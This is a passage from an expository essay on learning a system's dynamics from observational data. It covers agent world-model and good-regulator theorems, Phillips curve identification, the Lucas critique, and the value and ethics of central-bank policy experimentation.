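Two papers examine the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random and to agents that cannot observe the full state, provided δ is below one half. The goals still refer to the true states, though. If they referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden part. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent that ignores its history can meet a fixed success standard on goals of every length. They therefore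 test competence one transition at a time, which gives tighter estimates. For P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the error limit falls from 0.073 to 0.019. The basic version of their test needs the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent in a known environment but cannot be used to explore an unknown one.

These theorems do not contradict the orbit experiment, because they recover a table of transition probabilities, which is a black-box model. Applied to the heated room, the method could reveal how temperature responds to heating but could not separate R from η. Similarly, Richens and colleagues point out that when two variables change in the same step, the probabilities are usually consistent with either one causing the other, and that an agent needs to know which is the cause only if it has to cope with changes to the environment itself.

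### What the good regulator theorem proves

An older and better-known result is the *good regulator theorem*, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970 in a paper whose title claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People still cite the theorem in this form. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for instance, accepts that it shows effective regulation requires a model.

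Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby's proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". In Conant and Ashby's setup, the best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, measured by its *entropy*. The simplest of these always respond to the same state of the system with the same action, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model. Richens and colleagues object that the mapping can be constant. If one action is best in every state, a regulator that always takes it counts as a model of the system, although nobody could use it to predict anything. Low entropy is also a poor standard of success, since a room that is always at 50 degrees has zero entropy even if that is the wrong temperature.

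Virgo and colleagues replace the theorem with one about how an observer can interpret a regulator. They call a regulator good if, given a suitable starting state, it keeps the combined system within an acceptable set of states. An observer can describe any such regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with its measurements. But these beliefs may be trivial, such as "the temperature is somewhere in the acceptable range", and they depend on how the observer chooses to describe the regulator. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 is a good regulator by this definition, though it contains no estimate of R, C or η.

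The *internal model principle* in control engineering is a more specific result. A controller that must cancel a persistent disturbance exactly, even when the plant differs somewhat from its description, must be able to generate the same kind of signal itself. For a constant push, this means accumulating past errors until the correction equals the push. The principle requires a model of the disturbance, which may be far simpler than the plant.

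### Does correcting a system require comprehending it?

If correcting a system means returning a measured output to its target, it doesn't require understanding how the system works. The same thermostat can work equally well in two rooms with different heaters, and a fixed gain can stabilise an aircraft whose elevator strength is only roughly known. The controller needs to measure the error, push in the right direction and act quickly enough. Its designer needs to know that the measured output is the one that matters.

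The claim is much stronger for corrections that change the system itself. The owner of the room can reach any temperature with the thermostat, but has to know η to decide whether a new heater would reduce the bill. Even then, the owner needs only η, not the whole physics of the building. So how much someone must understand to make a correction depends on what it changes and whether past records include similar changes.

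It also matters who holds the model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) suggests that an intelligence service as a whole may understand something even though the model is spread across files, algorithms and clerks. On this view, a controller, or an organisation that uses one, could understand a plant even if none of the staff do. That may be enough for routine operation, but people who want to overrule or redesign the controller need a model they can use themselves.

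Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model of the environment from the agent, because it is hard to correct a black-box AI system that operates in an environment its supervisors do not understand. Their theorem guarantees that a competent enough agent contains the information for such a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The extracted model describes the environment, not which goals the agent would pursue if left to itself. It may also be too large to read, since an environment with ten variables of ten levels each has ten billion states. In that case, people would still need a shorter description, like R and C for the room, to decide what to change.

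## Can an economy's dynamics be worked out from its statistics?

Economists trying to work out an economy's dynamics rely mostly on short records of its ordinary operation. US statistics from 1957 to mid-2018 cover 246 quarters and nine recessions. Neighbouring quarters also resemble each other. If economic activity and the disturbances to inflation both keep 90% of their value from one quarter to the next, an ordinary regression of inflation on activity over those 246 quarters is about as precise as one on 26 independent observations. Large independent shocks, such as the oil crises of the 1970s, are rare.

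The records also come from a closed loop, since central banks and governments react to the economy they are trying to steer. Unlike an aircraft, an economy is made up of people who form expectations about policy and change their behaviour when it changes.

### How good policy hides the Phillips curve

Central banks use the Phillips curve, which links inflation to economic activity, to judge how much activity they must give up to lower inflation. In its simplest form it is

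π = κ·x + v

Here π is inflation's distance from its target, and x is the *output gap*, the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. The slope κ is positive because a booming economy pushes up wages and prices. The disturbance v is a *cost shock*, such as a jump in oil prices.

Suppose that the central bank can set x, knows κ and wants to minimise π² + λ·x², where λ is the weight it puts on stable output. Substituting the Phillips curve and setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

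κ·π + λ·x = 0, so π = −(λ/κ)·x

The bank answers a rise in costs by slowing the economy until the two losses balance. Combining this rule with the Phillips curve gives x = −κ·v/(κ² + λ) and π = λ·v/(κ² + λ). With κ = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, the statistics look like this:

| Cost shock v | Output gap x | Inflation π |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1 | −0.2 |
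| −0.6 | 2 | −0.4 |

A regression of inflation on the output gap x gives a slope of −0.2, although the true slope κ is +0.1. Every point lies on the bank's rule, and none of the movement is along the Phillips curve. A boom in consumer demand would reveal κ by changing x while v stayed the same, but the bank cancels such booms before they affect inflation. More data would not help, since every new quarter would fall on the same line.

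This argument comes from McLeay and Tenreyro's *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019), which uses a version where inflation also depends on expected future inflation. In 1,000 simulated quarters with a true slope of 0.1275, their regression estimated a slope of −0.167. If the bank can commit to a plan in advance, the points scatter more and the estimated slope is −0.085, which still has the wrong sign. They mention an analogy, credited to Milton Friedman, of a room with a thermostat. If the thermostat works perfectly, the temperature never changes however much fuel the heater burns, and a statistician could conclude that fuel does not heat the room.

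Mistakes by the bank can make the curve visible again because they act as an accidental probing signal. McLeay and Tenreyro added random errors to the bank's rule. When the errors had the same variance as the cost shocks, the estimated slope was still negative, at −0.087. When their variance was 100 times larger, a regression that allowed for expected inflation recovered a slope of 0.1275.

No real central bank controls output this precisely, so the theory matters only if actual policy comes close enough. McLeay and Tenreyro tested this with a large Bank of England forecasting model. When they simulated it with an estimated policy rule for the Bank, the data showed a Phillips curve with the right sign. When they replaced that rule with the best possible policy, the sign reversed. Real data may therefore understate the slope without hiding it completely.

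The American evidence on the Phillips curve is mixed. The slopes below relate core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to the gap between unemployment and its estimated sustainable rate. The Phillips curve predicts higher inflation when unemployment is low, so here the slope should be negative.

| Period | Chair of the Federal Reserve | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1957–1971 | Martin | −0.94 |
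| 1971–1980 | Burns, Miller | 0.21 |
| 1981–1983 | Volcker, early years | −2.27 |
| 1984–1988 | Volcker, later years | 0.01 |
| 1989–2007 | Greenspan | 0.15 |
| 2007–2018 | Bernanke, Yellen | −0.13 |

The Phillips curve may have flattened since the early 1980s, or the Federal Reserve may have become better at offsetting the demand shocks that reveal its slope. Regressions of inflation on unemployment cannot separate the two explanations. Removing cost shocks from the data would help, but economists have to find and measure all of them. Robert Gordon has done this since the 1980s, and when he extended the end of his sample from 1996 to 2013, his estimated slope flattened from −0.50 to −0.31. McLeay and Tenreyro suggest that recent cost shocks are harder to identify than the oil shocks of the 1970s.

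### People who respond to policy

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that even a correctly estimated relation can fail when policymakers use it. Suppose that inflation equals whatever people expect plus half the output gap, and that it has hovered around 2% for so long that everybody expects 2%. A regression finds

inflation = 2 + 0.5·x

A government could conclude from this that it can keep output 2% above the sustainable level by accepting 3% inflation. In the first year, that would be true. But if people then expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's, keeping output at that level raises inflation to 4% in the second year and 7% in the fifth. The regression described the past accurately, but its constant term was an expectation of inflation that depended on the old policy.

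The *Lucas critique* is that households and firms choose their behaviour partly by anticipating policy, so the coefficients describing that behaviour may change whenever the policy rule does. The black-box model of the heated room had a similar weakness.

Thomas Sargent showed in the same year that data from a single policy regime may not reveal whether the problem exists. Let m be the money supply, which the central bank sets by the rule m(t) = 0.5·m(t−1) + a surprise. In one theory, only the surprises affect output. People know the rule and expect 0.5·m(t−1), so output is

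y(t) = m(t) − 0.5·m(t−1) + noise

In a rival theory, money itself affects output, with a coefficient of 1 on this period's money and −0.5 on last period's. The two theories give identical equations, so they are *observationally equivalent*, but they predict different effects of policy. If the bank announces that it will hold m one unit higher permanently, the first theory predicts no effect and the second predicts that output will stay half a unit higher.

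A change in the rule would distinguish the two theories. If the bank carried over 0.9 of last period's money instead of 0.5, the coefficient on m(t−1) would move to −0.9 under the first theory and stay at −0.5 under the second. Economists therefore value abrupt policy changes, but these are rare and other things usually change at the same time.

### Reading causes from vector autoregressions

Large economic models of the 1960s and 1970s dealt with feedback by assuming that certain variables had no direct effect on others. Christopher Sims called many of these assumptions "incredible" in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980). He proposed the *vector autoregression*, which predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables. With eight variables and four quarters of past values, each equation has 33 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 246 quarters of data.

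A vector autoregression can forecast without any theory of the economy, but identifying causes requires further assumptions. Suppose its one-quarter forecast errors for output and the interest rate each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. An economist who assumes that interest rates take more than a quarter to affect output concludes that the central bank raises the rate by 0.3 when output is one unit higher than expected. Another, who assumes that the bank learns about output only after the quarter ends, concludes that an unexpected rate rise of one unit raises output by 0.3. Both versions fit the data equally well, and the second is hard to believe only because of what economists know from other sources.

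Two variables require one such assumption. In general, n variables require n·(n − 1)/2, so eight require 28. Economists have used assumptions about timing, about which shocks can have permanent effects, and about the signs of effects, such as that tighter policy does not raise prices. All of these approaches also assume that the chosen variables contain enough information to reconstruct the shocks. If firms hear of a tax rise a year before it appears in the statistics, their reaction shows up in the data first and is attributed to something else.

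### Structural models and their hidden parameters

The other response to Lucas was to model the decisions of households and firms. *Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* models derive these decisions from preferences, technology and expectations of policy. The models' parameters are supposed to stay the same when policy changes.

The parameters can be hard to identify. In a standard model, the slope of the Phillips curve is

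κ = ζ·(1 − θ)·(1 − 0.99·θ)/θ

where θ is the fraction of firms that keep their prices unchanged in a quarter, and ζ measures how strongly costs rise with activity. If θ is 0.75 and ζ is 2, κ is about 0.17. It is also about 0.17 if θ is two thirds and ζ is 1. Prices last a year on average in the first case and nine months in the second, but inflation and output depend only on κ, so they look the same.

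Canova and Sala (2009), in *Back to Square One*, found that such problems are widespread in these models. Some parameters disappear from the solution, others matter only in combination, and many affect the model's predictions so little that a short record barely constrains them. Komunjer and Ng (2011), in *Dynamic Identification of Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Models*, derived conditions for checking in advance whether a model's parameters can be identified. These conditions have to allow for the same change of internal variables that made two models of stores and flows indistinguishable. Economists often assume likely values for weakly identified parameters beforehand, and the estimates then mostly reflect those assumptions. McLeay and Tenreyro cite a survey in which such models' estimates of the slope on the output gap ranged from 0 to 4.

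John Cochrane, in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules* (2011), argued that the central bank's own rule can be unidentifiable too. In his simplest example, investors hold bonds only if the interest rate i covers expected inflation, and the bank responds to inflation with strength φ:

i(t) = r + (expected π(t+1)) and i(t) = r + φ·π(t) + s(t)

Here r is a constant and s is a policy disturbance, a fraction ρ of which carries over to the next period. If φ is greater than 1, the only solution in which inflation does not explode is π(t) = −s(t)/(φ − ρ). Expected inflation is then ρ·π(t), so the interest rate is always r + ρ·π(t). With ρ = 0.7, a regression of the interest rate on inflation gives a coefficient of 0.7 whether φ is 1.5 or 5.

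In this model the strong response is a threat that rules out explosive inflation, and the bank never has to carry it out. Other economists had used regressions to estimate that the Federal Reserve's response, φ, rose above 1 after 1979, and had credited that rise with the stable inflation that followed. Cochrane objected that, if the model is right, those regressions do not measure φ. Richer models can identify φ, but only with assumptions about disturbances that nobody observes directly.

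### Surprises around announcements

One remedy is to find policy changes that the state of the economy did not cause. Investors have already priced in what they expect from a central bank, so the change in interest rate futures prices in the half hour around an announcement measures the part of the decision they did not expect.

These surprises are small. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points and there are 240 of them, about 30 years of scheduled Federal Reserve meetings. By the sample-size rule for probing signals, the standard error of an estimated effect is the noise divided by 0.05·√240. If other influences typically move bond yields by 0.03 points in the same half hour, the standard error is 0.04 points for each point of surprise, which is precise. If other influences typically move inflation a year later by a full point, the standard error is 1.3, so an economist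 could easily miss an effect of half a point.

Better policy makes an economy's dynamics harder to work out from its statistics. Christina and David Romer used Federal Reserve records to build a widely used series of monetary policy shocks. According to McLeay and Tenreyro, the standard deviation of that series has been 2.5 times smaller since 1990 than before, so matching the earlier precision would take about six times as many observations. McLeay and Tenreyro also report that Barnichon and Mesters estimated a much steeper Phillips curve with the Romers' series than ordinary regressions give. For the period after 1990, Barnichon and Mesters used announcement surprises instead and found a flatter curve.

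An announcement may also tell investors something about the economy. If a rate rise persuades them that the central bank has seen signs of a boom, the response combines the effect of the rate with the effect of the news. Economists disagree about how much this matters, and some remove the part of each surprise that public information could have predicted.

### Comparing regions

Nakamura (2022) considers a hypothetical recession in Texas but not Illinois, and asks how much inflation falls in Texas relative to Illinois. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for both states, so it cannot offset a recession that hits only Texas. Comparing the two states in the same year also removes the effects of everything they share, including national policy and national cost shocks.

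McLeay and Tenreyro applied this idea to 28 metropolitan areas from 1990 to 2017. A regression of inflation on unemployment that pooled all the data gave a slope of −0.15. After they removed each area's average and the movements common to all areas in a year, the slope was −0.38. National data for a similar period gave a slope no steeper than −0.20. Taken literally, these estimates imply that lowering inflation by one point would require five points of extra unemployment at the national slope and 2.6 at the regional one.

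The comparison with national estimates is less direct than it looks. Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, show that regional regressions measure a different number,

ψ = κ/(1 − β·ρ)

where ρ is the fraction of a rise in unemployment that remains a quarter later and β, just below one, discounts the future. Firms that expect unemployment to last cut their prices more at once. With β = 0.99 and ρ = 0.9, ψ is about nine times κ, so a regional slope can look steep even when κ is small.

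Hazell and colleagues built price indexes for US states back to 1978, using goods and services that people buy locally. Firms often set the prices of other goods nationally, so those prices would show no regional slope however steep the national Phillips curve was. The state data gave a small slope even in the early 1980s, and it only halved after 1990. But when they did not remove movements common to all states, the slope before 1990 was 50 to 100 times steeper.

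They attribute the difference to expectations. When Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in the early 1980s, unemployment rose and inflation fell, which many economists took as evidence of a steep Phillips curve. But expectations of long-run inflation also fell by about four percentage points between 1981 and 1986. Because these expectations feed into current inflation one for one, their decline accounts for about two thirds of the fall in core inflation. On this reading, the slope of −2.27 in Volcker's early years mostly reflects people revising their beliefs about policy, as one would expect from the Lucas critique.

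Subtracting what the states share removes much of the information a central bank wants, so the state data cannot show how a national interest rate affects national inflation, or how a new policy would change expectations. Hazell and colleagues need a model of a monetary union to convert their regional slope into a national one, so the accuracy of the national slope depends on that model.

### Judging a new rule from past surprises

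A central bank usually wants to know what would happen under a different policy rule. Lucas's followers used structural models to answer this. In 1995, Sims and Tao Zha proposed a method that needs only the estimated effects of one kind of policy surprise. It adds a new surprise in every period to make the alternative rule hold. The method is open to the Lucas critique because the people in the calculation never learn that the rule has changed.

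McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that surprises can be enough if they include news about future policy. An invented example shows how. Under the current rule, the bank sets the interest rate at 1.5 times inflation (both measured from their normal levels), and an oil shock raises inflation by 2 points this quarter and 1 point next quarter. The rate therefore rises by 3 points and then 1.5. Suppose economists have estimated the effects of two surprises:

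- An extra point on the rate this quarter lowers this quarter's inflation by 0.5.
- An announcement now of an extra point next quarter lowers inflation by 0.4 this quarter and by 0.5 next quarter.

To find out what would happen if the rate were always twice inflation, we look for sizes p and q of the two surprises that make the new rule hold in both quarters:

3 + p = 2·(2 − 0.5·p − 0.4·q)

1.5 + q = 2·(1 − 0.5·q)

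The solution is q = 0.25 and p = 0.4, so inflation would be 1.7 and then 0.875. If people care only about the interest rates they expect, they respond the same way whether a given path comes from a new rule or from surprises under the old one. The calculation uses no equation for how people behave. The method of Sims and Zha would instead use the first surprise once in each quarter. It would put this quarter's inflation at 1.75 because nobody in the calculation expects the second rise.

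The result holds under these conditions:

- The economy responds in proportion to policy, so that doubling a surprise doubles its effect. This limits the method to changes in how a bank reacts to shocks, and it is poorly suited to a new inflation target.
- Policy affects people only through the path of the interest rate they expect. This fails if they also treat the rate as evidence of something the bank knows and they don't.
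- Economists know the effects of surprises about policy at every future date.

The last condition is far from achievable. McKay and Wolf had two series of surprises, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects. For each alternative rule, they combined the two to match the rule as closely as possible after a shock to investment technology. The match was close for several rules, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but it failed for a fixed interest rate because rates still fell considerably. They attribute the successes partly to the shock fading quickly, and more persistent shocks would require evidence on more persistent policies.

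### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Core inflation in the United States rose from about 2% before the pandemic to 6.6% in September 2022, when unemployment was about one point below most estimates of its sustainable rate. Low unemployment directly accounts for about 0.4 points of that rise, using the Phillips curve slope that McLeay and Tenreyro found for metropolitan areas.

Economists have offered different explanations for the rest. *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023) attributes most of the initial surge to energy and food prices and shortages. *It's Baaack* (Benigno and Eggertsson, 2023) argues that the Phillips curve becomes much steeper when there are more vacancies than unemployed people, which had rarely happened in the decades before. Both explanations are compatible with a flat curve in the data from 1990 to 2017, because those years contain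 little information about very tight labour markets. If the curve bends, McKay and Wolf's first condition fails too, and the effects of past surprises would be a poor guide to policy in an overheated economy.

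## Should policymakers experiment on an economy to learn how it responds?

A central bank could get clearer evidence about the economy by varying its policy on purpose, much as engineers vary the power on the line between Oregon and southern California. In most of the small models of inflation and unemployment that economists have used to study this, the best policy includes a little experimentation, but a bank that only learns from events does almost as well.

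### Doing less when the effect is uncertain

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should act differently from one who knows. The reason is the same as for the aircraft, whose controller should move an elevator of uncertain strength less than its best estimate suggests. Wieland (1998), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, worked this out for a Phillips curve of the form

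change in inflation = 0.5·(6 − unemployment rate) + noise

The 6 is the *natural rate*, the unemployment rate at which inflation stays constant. Both it and the slope of 0.5 are estimates. Suppose that inflation is one point above target and the bank cares about nothing else. Under certainty equivalence it raises unemployment to 8%, which should remove the whole excess within a year. But if the slope has a standard error of 0.4 and unemployment has averaged 6% in the past, raising it by x points leaves an expected squared miss of

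(1 − 0.5·x)² + 0.16·x²

on top of the ordinary noise. This is 0.64 when x is 2 and reaches its minimum of 0.39 when x is about 1.2. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, gave central banks similar advice: work out the change that would get policy right, and then do less.

The bank's best choice also depends on its experience, because it knows the curve best near the unemployment rates it has seen most often. If unemployment averaged 5.6% in the past, the best cautious choice is about 7.1% instead of 7.2%. In Wieland's simulation with these numbers, the cautious bank takes about four years to bring inflation back to target.

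Caution also slows learning, as it did for the aircraft. A rise of 2 points in unemployment adds roughly 2.7 times as much information about the slope as a rise of 1.2 points.

### Policies that hide their own mistakes

A steady policy can stop a government from learning how the economy responds. Suppose a government chooses the inflation rate v each year to minimise U² + v², where U is the number of points by which unemployment exceeds its goal. It believes that U = 4 − v, so it chooses v = 2 and expects U to be 2. But policy actually has no effect on unemployment, and U averages 2 whatever the government does. Every year's figures match the forecast, so the government keeps inflation at 2% even though this does not lower unemployment. It would discover its mistake if it tried zero inflation, because it would expect U to rise to 4 and see it stay at 2.

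A government that doubts its estimate of the slope might still not experiment. Moving away from the familiar point looks risky in both directions, and only the value of the information could justify it. As uncertainty shrinks, that value falls faster than the loss from a small probe. A policymaker who discounts the future may therefore stop probing before learning the true slope, just as further probing was not worthwhile for an aircraft with fewer than 250 steps left to fly.

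A policymaker's beliefs about the economy can settle on something false, which economists call *incomplete learning*. Wieland summarises the theory, which Kiefer and Nyarko developed for a policymaker who takes the value of information fully into account. The policymaker's beliefs always settle. They settle on the truth if the policy keeps varying, but may settle on something false if it converges to a fixed setting. Even then, the policymaker will know the average outcome at that setting. In related work by Kasa, a central bank that starts out believing in a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment can choose policies that sustain that belief when no such trade-off exists.

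Random shocks can prevent this. With Wieland's Phillips curve, the central bank must keep responding to new shocks to control inflation, so unemployment never stops varying. Even a cautious bank therefore eventually learns the slope and the natural rate if both are constant. If the natural rate keeps drifting, the bank never finishes learning it.

A mistaken belief can last a long time without being permanent. *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning* (Wieland, 1999) simulates a central bank facing the kind of uncertainty that followed German reunification. A bank that kept learning separate from control could leave money growth and inflation too high for a long time, as happened after reunification. A bank that took the value of information into account stabilised the economy better and was less likely to develop this bias. The match with history shows that the explanation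 is possible, but other causes could have produced the same rise.

### How much the best policy experiments

Wieland solved the Phillips curve problem numerically to find the best balance between caution and experimentation. The bank's beliefs about the slope and the natural rate are part of the state, as in the Bellman equation for dual control. In the solution, the bank responds to inflation more strongly than a purely cautious bank would, which lets it learn faster without adding random noise to its policy.

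Wieland compared cases in which the estimated slope was between 1.5 and 2.5 standard errors from zero. The best policy was almost always bolder than the cautious one but gentler than certainty equivalence. The exception was at 1.5 standard errors with inflation close to target, where the best policy moved unemployment further than certainty equivalence would. With even greater uncertainty, it moved unemployment away from the natural rate purely to learn, even though inflation was exactly on target.

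The incentive to experiment was relatively weak when inflation was far from target, because the bank had to move unemployment a lot anyway. It was also weaker when the bank weighted next year's losses at 75% of this year's instead of 95%. In a revised version of the paper, Wieland (2003) let workers, firms and investors form rational expectations about inflation, and the best amount of experimentation fell further.

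### Two theories that fit the same fifteen years

Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, measured the value of experimentation when the policymaker does not know which of two theories is true. One theory, which many economists associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, says that a government can buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. The other, from Robert Lucas, says that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. Fitted to US data from mid-1948 to early 1963, the two models are

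Samuelson–Solow: U(t) = 0.23 + 0.797·U(t−1) − 0.276·π(t) + noise

Lucas: U(t) = 0.07 + 0.847·U(t−1) − 0.249·(π(t) − v(t−1)) + noise

Here U is unemployment minus the natural rate, in percentage points, and π is inflation over the quarter. The planned rate v, which the public knows, differs from actual inflation by a random shock of about 0.55 points. The two models fit the data almost equally well but imply very different policies. In the Samuelson–Solow model, unemployment stays about 1.1 points above the natural rate if the government plans zero inflation, and planning inflation of about 3.3% a year removes the gap. In the Lucas model, the gap averages about 0.5 points under any plan, so the best plan is always zero inflation.

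The policymaker starts with a probability that each model is true and updates it every quarter by Bayes' rule. Cogley and colleagues compare two ways of choosing policy. A *planned* learner considers how today's decision will affect its later beliefs. A *passive* learner also updates its beliefs, but makes each decision as if those beliefs would never change again. Both want to keep unemployment at the natural rate, and give inflation a tenth as much weight.

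The table shows the median number of quarters until the policymaker assigns the true model a probability of about 99%, starting with unemployment at the natural rate:

| True model | Initial probability of the true model | Planned learner | Passive learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samuelson–Solow | 1% | 247 | 267 |
| Lucas | 1% | 97 | 107 |
| Samuelson–Solow | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 50% | 87 | 93 |

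Planning shortened the wait by about 10% on average, or about two years. But a learner who planned and began almost certain of Lucas's model when it was false still typically needed 62 years to correct the mistake. Waits also varied between simulations by much more than planning saved. In the same case, the middle 80% of waits ranged from about 37 to 122 years.

The policymaker's initial belief explains much of the difference between the first two rows. A policymaker who believes Lucas is right plans almost no inflation, so nearly all the information comes from shocks. For the probability of the true model to rise from 1% to 99%, its odds must rise almost 10,000-fold, or about 3.5% a quarter over 267 quarters. A policymaker who believes Samuelson and Solow are right raises planned inflation in recessions and lowers it in booms, and these movements soon reveal the error if the belief is wrong.

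Planned learning also reduced the policymaker's total expected loss only slightly, by well under 1% at most. Random shocks to inflation and unemployment already provide evidence that gradually distinguishes the models, and a passive learner gains more evidence by using stimulus in recessions. The planned learner uses somewhat more stimulus when unemployment is high, because trying it then does the least harm.

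Some effects were larger. When Lucas's model was true, average inflation over ten years was up to about 40% higher under the passive learner, who took longer to abandon the useless stimulus. Experimentation also helped considerably more when the policymaker cared equally about inflation and unemployment, because passive policy then varied less and produced less information. With a weight on inflation of 16, both policymakers kept inflation so low that the gain from experimentation was again very small.

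Cogley and colleagues warn that the policymaker in their study faces an unusually easy problem. The policymaker knows every coefficient in both models, one of which is true, and the models differ clearly. The researchers write that if a real central bank's doubts are broader and vaguer, their calculations greatly understate how hard it is to learn and decide. Greater difficulty need not make experiments less valuable, since there is more to gain from them when passive learning is slow, but it does make good experiments harder to design.

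### When the public learns too

Learning itself can be harmful if people's expectations affect the economy. Svensson and Williams (2008), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty*, studied a Phillips curve in which inflation depends partly on expected future inflation. The economy switches at random between two versions, with a 2% chance of switching each period, and neither the central bank nor the public directly observes which one applies.

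In one example, the slope on the output gap was either 0.05 or 0.25. A bank that learned passively did slightly worse than one that ignored the data, adding roughly 0.3 to 0.7 to an expected loss of 20 to 28. Planned experimentation reduced the loss by only about 0.02. Svensson and Williams attribute the harm from learning at least partly to their assumption that the public has the same information as the bank and learns with it. Expectations then react to each new observation, which makes inflation harder to stabilise. The best experimental policy was slightly gentler than the passive one because smaller movements in the economy made beliefs change less.

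Their other example shows that caution is not a general rule either. The bank was unsure whether expected inflation had a weight of 0.8 or 0.2, with past inflation making up the rest. This uncertainty made the best response to inflation stronger than it would have been with a constant weight of 0.5.

Learning looks more useful in other models. In *Optimal Monetary Policy under Uncertainty in DSGE Models*, also from 2008, Svensson and Williams found substantial gains from learning in a model estimated on US data. But the gains from deliberate experimentation were generally small in their examples. They call this result preliminary because the calculations are feasible only for small models.

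### Four centuries of gentle probing

Cogley and colleagues' policymaker only has to choose between two models. A bank that wanted to measure the slope of the Phillips curve directly could move the output gap up or down by s points at random each quarter. Suppose that other influences on inflation have a standard deviation of 0.5 points a quarter, and the bank wants a standard error of 0.05. A true slope of 0.1 would then be two standard errors from zero. The sample-size rule gives

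N = (0.5/(0.05·s))² = 100/s²

| Size of the probe (points of output) | Quarters needed | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | about 6 |

The sum of the squared probes is 100 in every row, so using smaller probes does not reduce the total disturbance. A bank whose losses are quadratic incurs the same total loss from 400 years of small probes as from six years of large ones. The slower test has a smaller loss only if the bank discounts future losses.

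The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that policy can move output to a new level every quarter and that inflation reacts at once. If each setting had to last a year to show its effect, and other influences on inflation were just as persistent, collecting the 100 observations could take a century. The slope would also have to stay constant throughout.

Testing in many places at once would be faster. Fifty regions, each running independent probes of a quarter of a point, would supply 1,600 observations in eight years. But the authorities would have to vary something local, such as taxes or public spending, and the results would miss national effects, as the regional Phillips curves do.

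### The objections of Blinder and Lucas

Blinder wrote in 1998 that you don't experiment on a real economy "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates". Lucas wrote in 1981 that large social experiments may be instructive but "are best admired at a distance". He thought economists should have some confidence in the parts of a programme before running it at their neighbours' expense.

One reply to Blinder is that nobody proposes to experiment solely for better estimates. In the Bellman equation, information has value only if it leads to better policy later. A central bank also cannot avoid influencing what it learns, since even a constant policy produces data, though less informative data. Joseph Stiglitz, as chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, asked in 1997 whether some policies could reduce the uncertainty about the natural rate. Refusing to experiment can also harm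 the public, as when a government keeps inflation at 2% for no benefit.

Lucas's advice to test the parts first is sound when a small trial works the same way as the full programme, as it may for a training scheme or a stock-market rule. It helps less with monetary policy, whose effects depend on what the whole country expects.

Cogley and colleagues suggest that Blinder and Lucas may have doubted that the policymaker's list of models includes a correct one. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England working paper from 1999, raises a similar concern that Brainard's approach takes the structure of the model as given, although economists may be unsure which variables belong in it. These doubts are a strong argument against fine-tuned experiments, because the small gains in these studies come from the best possible experiment, and many other experiments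 do worse than none. If the most a bank can gain is under 1%, a slightly wrong design could easily turn the gain into a loss.

### Consent

People can refuse to join a drug trial, but they cannot opt out of an experiment with their country's interest rate. The models add up losses across everyone and over time, so an experiment that raises unemployment by a percentage point in one quarter and lowers it in the next looks almost neutral. But the people who lose their jobs in the first quarter may not be the ones hired in the second. The harm also comes early and the benefits late, so over a 25-year experiment many of the people harmed would not see the improved policy.

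Svensson and Williams mention "difficult ethical and other issues" and note in *Bayesian and Adaptive Optimal Policy under Model Uncertainty* (2007) that some people may find policy experiments objectionable. They see this as one attraction of passive learning. If the gain from experimenting is as small as their results suggest, a central bank has little reason to face these issues.

An elected legislature could consent to such experiments on the public's behalf. Legislatures already set the goals of many central banks, but a mandate to keep prices stable and employment high does not clearly allow a bank to miss those goals on purpose. A legislature could authorise a test with a maximum size and an end date, though stopping rules like Bonneville's would work poorly on an economy because it reacts slowly.

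Asking for consent also means announcing the experiment, which can change its result. An announced experiment can still test whether Samuelson and Solow or Lucas were right, because their models differ on the effect of inflation that people expect. But the announcement is a problem if the bank wants to know the effect of surprises. People may also respond less to a rate rise they know is a short test than to one they expect to last.

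A milder kind of experiment would avoid much of this difficulty. When a rate-setting committee considers two decisions equally good, it could choose between them by lot and publish the result later. The committee would expose nobody to a policy it thought worse, and the choice would be unrelated to the state of the economy, like a probing signal. But the evidence would accumulate slowly. Suppose the two options are a quarter of a point apart, and the committee draws lots twice a year for 30 years. If other influences move inflation by a full point a year after each decision, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about one point of inflation for each point on the interest rate, only slightly better than the 1.3 from announcement surprises.

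## What happened when regulators experimented on live markets?

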